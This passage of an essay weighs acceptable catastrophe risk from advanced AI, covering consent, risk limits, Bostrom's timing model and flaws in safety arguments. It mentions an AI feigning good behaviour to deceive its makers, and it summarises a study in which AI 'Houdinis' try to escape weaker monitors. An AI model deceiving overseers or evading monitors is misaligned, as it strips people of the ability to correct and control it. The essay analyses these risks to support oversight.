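When a claim about the screening agent lapses, the developer can run new tests, prove the theorem again or revise the safety case. These remedies work only if people survive the failure, notice it and still control the system. If an AI system caused human extinction or permanently took control of the world, nobody could correct the failure.

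Many people who want proof of safety, or something close to it, start from this difference. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some failures of an advanced AI system would be vast and permanent.
2. Nobody could learn from such a failure and try again.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.
4. A risk like this is tolerable only if its probability is extremely small.
5. Tests and expert judgement can't show that a probability is that small.

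If all five are true, "it will probably be fine" is not a good enough reason to release the system, and the developer has to offer a stronger one or wait.

### Would the failure be permanent?

A very large disaster can still be recoverable. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gives Whitworth several examples, including a small engineered pandemic and cyberattacks that bring down global communications. He thinks each could lead to thousands or millions of deaths. But people could still respond, and the head of one AI company told Russell that the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate AI. A dangerous order that got past the screening agent would probably cause this kind of harm. The outbreak might be terrible, but the survivors could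 shut the system down and change the rules.

The argument that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe needs more assumptions. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) bases it on three claims: that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that they may do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers prevent this. Häggström considers the timing the most open to reasonable debate.

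In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people have to get a dangerously powerful AI right on the "first critical try". They can learn a lot from weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He also expects some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its makers, to appear only in very capable systems, so lessons from weaker systems might not carry over.

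*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. This would give people more warnings and more chances to correct mistakes, but it would help only if they could respond faster than the harm spread.

### When average performance is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters, and the developer can retrain the system long before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible.

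Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can matter, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right aims, to be at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose the screening agent wrongly refuses harmless orders, which costs the companies up to $10,000 a day, and the developer retrains it every night. If we treat each day as one decision, $k$ is 1 and $T$ is 3,650 over ten years. The formula then gives a total of about $600,000, or $165 a day, ignoring a constant factor. The average daily cost falls the longer the agent runs, because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$. Nobody has to predict which orders the agent will wrongly refuse, because each mistake becomes training data.

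Suppose that one day's mistakes could cost a trillion dollars. The formula gives $60 trillion, so an agent could meet the goal and still cause 60 such disasters. Retraining can't prevent the first one, because the developer learns from it only after it happens.

Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish between refusing a safe order and approving a dangerous one. An agent that wrongly refuses 0.1% of orders and approves a single order that starts a catastrophe might make only about a tenth as many mistakes as one that wrongly refuses 1% but never approves a dangerous order.

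Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for "convex" training problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. The error surfaces of neural networks don't have this shape, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect similar results for them. He also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly, which he thinks is the main difficulty. Even low-stakes decisions can add up to disaster if people don't understand them. Christiano imagines a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things get worse one step at a time without anyone seeing why.

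The screening agent makes both kinds of decision. Customers complain about wrongful refusals, so the developer can correct them. Nobody complains about a wrongful approval, and the companies can't undo one after the parcel leaves. Average performance is therefore a reasonable standard for refusals but a poor one for approvals.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump over a bridge that is opening for a ship. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the passenger's family, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5 but, unlike the driver, had not asked the people who would bear the risk. The benefits of GPT-5 could be far greater than five minutes saved, but the possible loss was also far greater, and nobody had a reliable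 estimate of its probability.

Nobody can ask everyone on Earth for consent and respect every refusal. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that giving each person a veto would block any project that affects many people, and that anything less should not be called "informed consent". Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. His later *Full speed ahead!* suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

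Consent is a weaker argument for requiring mathematical proof than it first seems, because a majority could vote to accept a risk of 1%, and a proof of safety wouldn't give a company permission to transform everybody's life. But consent affects who should have to show that a risk is small.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody can bring the risk to zero. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street has a greater than $10^{-30}$ chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI system with a risk that small. Russell has at times set a stricter standard. He told Whitworth that creating superintelligence is like putting the whole world on a plane that never lands, and that we shouldn't board unless we are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job. Nobody could meet that standard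 if it were taken literally.

A risk of one in a million is harder to judge. With eight billion people alive, it equals 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls a lot for one product. He doesn't treat this as decisive and doesn't name a limit of his own. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because 35 releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not.

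Russell gets a much lower limit by comparing AI with nuclear power. He told Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He gave a figure of one in 100 million per year in testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, and compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

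The nuclear figure varies by source. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's comparison with one in a million instead of one in ten million. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite a US limit of one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage. Applying Russell's ratio to that limit raises the limit for extinction to between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

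Russell makes the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Extinction would kill a million times as many people as a meltdown with 8,000 deaths. If the limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of one in 10,000 for such a meltdown would become one in ten billion for extinction.

| Event | Limit | Who set or suggested it |
|---|---|---|
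| Failure of a flight-control function | One in a billion per hour | Aviation guideline |
| Fatal aircraft accidents | One in 100,000 per hour | US aviation regulator |
| Damage to a reactor's core | One in 10,000 per year | US nuclear regulator |
| Catastrophe from an AI system | 0.1% per deployment window | Clymer and colleagues, as an example |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% in total | Aaronson |
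| Extinction caused by AI | One in 100 million to one in a billion per year | Russell |

For now, the choice among Russell's possible limits makes little practical difference. According to Whitworth, the heads of Anthropic and Google have put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25% and 10% respectively. Russell says that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio is right if a 10% risk is spread over a century. If the same 10% risk falls within the next decade, the ratio is ten times as high.

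Limits this low support the premise that tests cannot be enough. By the rule of three, showing that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take 300 million years without a failure. Even one in 100,000 would take 300,000 years, and the first failure would itself be the irreversible catastrophe.

AI companies have generally set limits in terms other than probability. Häggström describes OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which rated a model from "low" to "critical" for its abilities in hacking, weapons, persuasion and acting on its own. These ratings determined whether OpenAI could release the model, so the limits applied to the model's abilities, not to the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's 2026 reports do rate that probability, but in words rather than numbers. Russell told NDTV that he wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence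 (*Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*).

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after an estimate of the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark says it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He hopes that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on global safety rules. His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

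The research behind this is the paper by Engels and colleagues, of whom Tegmark is one. It examines whether a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one. In each of four games, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the Guard looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program.
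- **Wargames:** an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers gave each model a rating as in chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The researchers then fitted lines relating each model's rating in a game to its general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

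With these lines, they calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time holds only 51% of the time. For a final model 400 points above the first Guard, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

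The results for Backdoor Code and Wargames are equivalent to failure rates of about 90%, though the paper's main text gives no overall figure of 90%. These rates are for one method of oversight against the Houdinis, models that the researchers instructed to defeat it. The probability of losing control also depends on the chance that a real system would try to defeat oversight. If that chance were 20% and the games were realistic, the probability would be about 18%.

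The games aren't very realistic. In Wargames, the model that decides the outcome is making up a story, and the same invented scientist turned up in 12% of the games. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue and that the links in the chain fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that playing a game about escape is very different from escaping. They present the method as a first step and say it could estimate the real probability if researchers applied it to more realistic settings. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, but unlike most other estimates, it comes from stated assumptions that critics can examine.

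### The cost of waiting

The case against very low limits starts from the roughly 170,000 deaths that already occur every day. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Russell accusing governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. A superintelligence with the right aims might cure diseases, reverse ageing, help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and without it these dangers remain.

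His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

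This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also uses the model to compare launching now with launching later. He finds that waiting at most a few years is usually best, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety improves fastest once researchers can study the finished system. The best policy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

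On this view, meeting a very low risk limit could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths, and about that many people die of ordinary causes every 68 minutes. If a safe superintelligence really would prevent those deaths, a company that waited a year to remove the risk would let 62 million people die to save an expected 8,000. Removing a 1% risk would justify a delay of up to about 16 months. Bostrom's approach therefore strongly supports verification that quickly reduces a large risk, but gives almost no support to spending years making a small risk tiny.

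*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even greater risks.

One reply is that these calculations depend on who counts. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He had earlier estimated that $10^{16}$ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives, far more than the 62 million deaths during a year's delay. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that the best timing overall would also depend on other important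 factors.

Not everyone gives possible future people this much weight, so Häggström prefers to argue from the interests of people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects that most of them would reject Bostrom's gamble. He expects that most people, if asked, would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom also concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom includes this reluctance in his model, the best delays become somewhat longer.

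Häggström also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. But people who are dying now haven't agreed to wait, either. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A vote could decide when to launch, but the losing side would still bear a risk it had rejected.

Much also depends on whether the medical benefits require a dangerous system. If narrower AI tools could slow ageing, people would lose little by waiting much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could considerably delay the best launch date, but thinks the breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

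### A limit that nobody can measure

Critics can also object that a limit of one in 100 million is useless if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some such estimates concern extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Russell himself testified that it is very difficult to give a reliable percentage, partly because people don't understand how the systems work.

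Russell argues that developers should have to show that the risk is below a set limit before they release a system. Häggström agrees that the burden should be on developers. If nobody knew how to calculate whether a bridge would collapse, we wouldn't let a company open it.

With present methods, this rule would amount to a ban on the most powerful systems. Russell seems willing to accept that. In October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can do it safely, though he thinks a safe version is possible. Critics who believe that superintelligence would save millions of lives a year will think a ban would let too many people die, so the objection about measurement leads back to the harm of waiting.

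A limit can still guide the design of less powerful systems. If the DNA companies can't show that their agent's approvals are safe enough, they can take away its power to approve. An agent that can only refuse orders, or pass them to a person, can't cause a catastrophe by approving a dangerous order. The companies would process orders more slowly, but they'd no longer need to know the agent's exact failure rate.

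### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

If the stakes are large enough, multiplying them by almost any probability gives an enormous number. Some of Bostrom's older estimates of the future population include people in other galaxies and minds that run on computers. Häggström notes that with these estimates, even a $10^{-30}$ chance of extinction can mean trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even everyday actions such as crossing a street. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. For this reason, Häggström won't call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden based on expected deaths alone.

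However, the main argument about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Häggström believes the present risk is at least 10%, and several heads of AI companies have given similar figures. A person who ignored every risk below one in 1,000 would still have to take these estimates seriously. Russell reaches his limit by comparing extinction with risks that societies already limit, not by multiplying a small probability by a huge number of future lives.

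The objection is a better reason to doubt precise limits. Whether the limit for extinction should be one in a million or one in a billion depends on how we weigh enormous losses, and decision theorists disagree about that. But distrust of multiplying small chances by enormous stakes also weakens the case for launching quickly. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at a 97% risk of extinction looks worthwhile only because a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people already expect.

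### How little Yudkowsky asks for

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that completes an important task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't demand mathematical proof, though readers of his 2013 argument about self-modification might expect him to, and he no longer cares which method achieves this. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that anyone who managed that could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

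Yudkowsky's figure is tens of millions of times higher than Russell's yearly limit because he was comparing it with near-certain death, not because he cares less about extinction. He believed that within two years of the first company gaining the power to destroy the world, about five others would have it too, so refusing to build the system would only delay disaster. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were calling for a global ban on advanced AI. If such a ban could work, he would have good reason to demand much more than a 50% chance of avoiding a billion deaths.

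Much of the dispute about AI safety is therefore about how dangerous the systems are, rather than how much danger to tolerate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25%. That would satisfy Yudkowsky's condition, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe the estimate, because he thinks current techniques are nowhere near giving even this modest level of confidence. Demanding a formal proof wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The two sides would first have to agree on what evidence could show that the risk is 10% rather than 99%.

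## When the risk estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose an AI company publishes an argument that its new system has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which would meet even Russell's strictest limit. Regulators would still have to decide how much to trust the argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. It leaves out the chance that the argument is mistaken, which may be far larger than one in a billion.

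### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let $X$ be the catastrophe, $A$ the statement that the argument is sound, and $\neg A$ the statement that it has a flaw. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose the regulators think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

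The total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The total stays about the same if the company refines its estimate to one in a trillion, or even if it argues that a catastrophe is impossible.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the company thinks, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise almost to certainty. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. The same doubts would leave an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe at about 10%.

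*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, in the debate about whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could make a black hole that destroys the Earth, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. A physicist who had written one argument every second since the Big Bang would have written fewer than $10^{18}$ arguments, so no track record could show that such arguments fail that rarely.

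### How often careful reasoning fails

Ord and colleagues used retractions of published papers as evidence of how often scientific work is flawed. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. Many errors never lead to a retraction, because a paper can be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

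People make mistakes in simple arithmetic even when lives depend on it. Studies of hospitals suggest staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not thousands of times better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

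A safety argument with many steps can be wrong even if a mistake in any one step is unlikely. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

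The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can exist only where their planet has survived. We would therefore see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common and the Earth had been lucky. They corrected for this and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

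The same often happens in mathematics. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new papers. Boas estimated that most new results were true, but that their proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". German mathematicians preparing David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them. She could repair all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. Gwern admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but most of it suggests that mathematicians make far more mistakes in their proofs than in deciding what is true.

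Computer-checked proofs provide a better test, because a person who translates a proof for the checker has to fill every gap. According to *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* (Chow, 2020), there seemed to be no convincing case of this exposing a significant error in 2014. By 2020 there were at least two. In 2026 the company Axiom Math checked the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

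Most of the errors this work exposed were minor, but Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) counts 34 significant ones, or about one for every 440 pages. One was a false key claim in a 1986 proof, to which Axiom's AI system found a counterexample. The classification itself was correct, and Axiom worked with two mathematicians who had spent decades on it to repair the gap with a new theorem.

Physicists often give fewer details than mathematicians. Focus.ua's *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки* describes how Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath used Lean to check a widely cited physics paper from 2006. The paper claimed that a certain condition guarantees stability in a theory of the Higgs boson, and Tooby-Smith found that it doesn't. Its authors agreed and promised a correction. This was the first physics paper he had checked this way. One case can't establish a rate,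 but he fears that many other papers contain similar errors.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw therefore looks too low for a long argument that only people have checked. The 1% risk if the argument is flawed is harder to judge. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them, which limits the damage when their proofs fail. Nobody has shown that AI developers have an equally good sense of which systems are safe.

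### Would an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to cause more, the fire could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer reported the danger to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe then calculated that such a fire was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

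Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the argument compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as X-rays. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three estimated it from the size of the nuclei. They calculated that the losses would always exceed the gains, so the fire would go out. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate and found that it was lower than the three had assumed.

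The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, before anyone had these measurements. The mathematician Richard Hamming once told a story about checking the arithmetic for a physicist who was calculating the probability that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody had done experiments at the energies involved. The physicist answered that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

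Even the 1946 report left some doubt about its main result. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, it ends by mentioning the "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and it calls for more work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory finally ruled out a runaway explosion in the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

The often-repeated claim that the scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck gave three in a million as the limit above which Compton would have refused to go ahead, and reported that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever"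 of ignition. Horgan's article gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, which shows how easily such numbers change in copying.

What physicists later learned justified Bethe's confidence. But in 1945 the sensible question was how likely his argument was to be wrong, and the conditions for checking it were poor. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. He suggests the project could have asked one team to make the best case against the test and another to analyse the danger from scratch.

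### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The scientists at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Castle Bravo at 60* that the fuel contained two forms of lithium and that the designers assumed only one would react. The supposedly inert form, lithium-7, contributed more energy than the other.

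The Castle Bravo test was the largest nuclear explosion the United States ever caused. Wind carried fallout over inhabited islands, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013, *Castle Bravo*). The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died.

The designers of Castle Bravo made a major error in a calculation fairly similar to the ignition calculation of 1945, even though they knew more about fusion than the wartime scientists and had spent much longer on their work. Ord therefore doubts that the wartime scientists managed the ignition risk well. He thinks we should demand a chance of less than 1% that such a calculation contains a major error.

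The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Bravo figure was a best estimate, whereas the ignition argument had a margin of safety. But a margin helps only with the reactions the scientists included, and the Bravo scientists left one out. Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction didn't ignite the air, but through it nuclear tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

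### What can go wrong under each standard

Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into an adequate theory ($T$), an adequate model of the particular case ($M$) and correct calculations ($C$). The chance that all three hold is

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an inadequate theory, since the physics of his time didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of Castle Bravo had a good theory, but their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

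A proof checker checks each step of a proof, much as the physicist asked Hamming to check his arithmetic, and it almost never makes a mistake. Suppose a long, human-written proof about the DNA-screening system has a 5% chance of containing a wrong step, and a 2% chance that its definition of "dangerous" or its model of the servers misses something important. A computer check might cut the 5% to one in a million, even allowing for occasional bugs like those in Lean's kernel. The chance of a flaw would then fall from about 7% to 2%, and checking the steps again would not reduce it further.

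In a discussion on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute gave a small example of how a proved theorem can still differ from the one intended. Someone who wants to state that a half is less than one might write "1/2 < 1" in Lean. Lean accepts a proof of this, but it treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the proof only shows that 0 is less than 1.

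Larger mismatches also occur. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Such a paper could easily mislead a regulator trying to find out what a developer had proved about an AI system.

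There was a better check on OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed the Lean statement matched the problem, although they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Having people check the statement and Lean check the proof is sensible when, as here, there is an established problem statement to compare with.

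A sound probability bound can fail in the same places, and also because its probabilities are wrong. Bengio and colleagues' cautious method requires the true theory to be on the developer's list. If there is a 1% chance that it isn't, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, however small the proved bound.

The most worrying flaw in statistical evidence is usually that the tests differ from real use. The 300,000 error-free tests of the screening agent put its error rate below about one in 100,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that real customers use disguises the testers didn't try, and that the agent would then approve 1% of dangerous orders. Averaged over both possibilities, its error rate could be about one in 2,000, fifty times the limit from the tests.

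The safety case for the screening agent is less sensitive to such errors because its claim is more modest. It put the yearly risk at 0.86% at most. If there is a 2% chance that the regulator has missed a serious flaw, and such a flaw would mean a 20% chance of a dangerous approval, the limit rises only to about 1.2%. Part of the 0.86% was already an allowance for routes to harm that nobody had thought of. A safety case can include doubts like this about its parts, but no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong.

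### Why a second argument is worth more than another digit

The company with the one-in-a-billion argument can't lower the total risk much by refining that argument, but adding a second one may lower it a great deal. Suppose the second also has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the two would fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is 1%, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to just over one in 100 million.

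How much a second argument lowers the risk depends on how unrelated its flaws are to those of the first. If one flaw in ten would affect both arguments, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000, and the total risk is about one in a million, a tenth of the risk with one argument alone.

CERN's safety analysis of black holes, which Steven Giddings and Mangano published in 2008, combines arguments in this way:

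- Several theories predict that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made similar black holes, and their charge would have stopped them inside the Earth, which is still here.
- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

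Each argument covers a case where the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any single argument, but they still wanted more work on the chance that all the arguments were wrong.

The DNA companies would have to look carefully for shared assumptions. The proof about the release gate and the tests of the agent seem different, but both may rely on the same biologists' definition of what counts as dangerous. If those biologists have overlooked a kind of pathogen, the gate will let it through and the testers won't include it. A separate group of biologists who have never seen the definition could provide a more independent check, especially if the companies paid them to find dangerous orders that it misses. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which one team estimates the risk, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each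 criticises the other.

They also suggest testing an argument by checking its predictions about smaller accidents. If the screening agent's safety case predicts one near miss a year and staff find five in the first month, the argument is probably wrong about serious failures too.

### Does this undermine every low estimate?

People can estimate some tiny probabilities well, even though any argument might be flawed. Lottery companies know the chance of winning to within a very small error, because the draw is simple and they can check their calculation against the results of many draws. A new AI system has neither advantage. The formula still allows high confidence when the evidence supports it, and each good independent argument reduces the remaining doubt.

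Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping it has no plausible way of causing a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reply is weaker when one choice has a known route to disaster.

The objection that the numbers are guesses is more serious. In 2008 Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a chance without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that the chance is far below 0.15%, because nothing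 in nature suggests that such collisions destroy planets. The formula can't settle this dispute, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues accept that this reasoning also applies to their own paper. They consider the case where there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take published risk figures at face value. In the example of the AI company, that leaves a 10% chance that the right figure is one in 100,000. The average is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published risk.

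A flawed safety argument may be much more likely to mean catastrophe for advanced AI than for a collider. If a regulator would put the yearly risk at 10% without the company's argument, a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed leaves a risk of about one in 10,000. To meet a limit of one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be one in 10 million. The record of published science and mathematics suggests that no single argument can come close to that reliability. The company could look for independent arguments, or make a flaw less dangerous by limiting what the system can do, as the DNA companies could by taking away their agent's power to approve orders.
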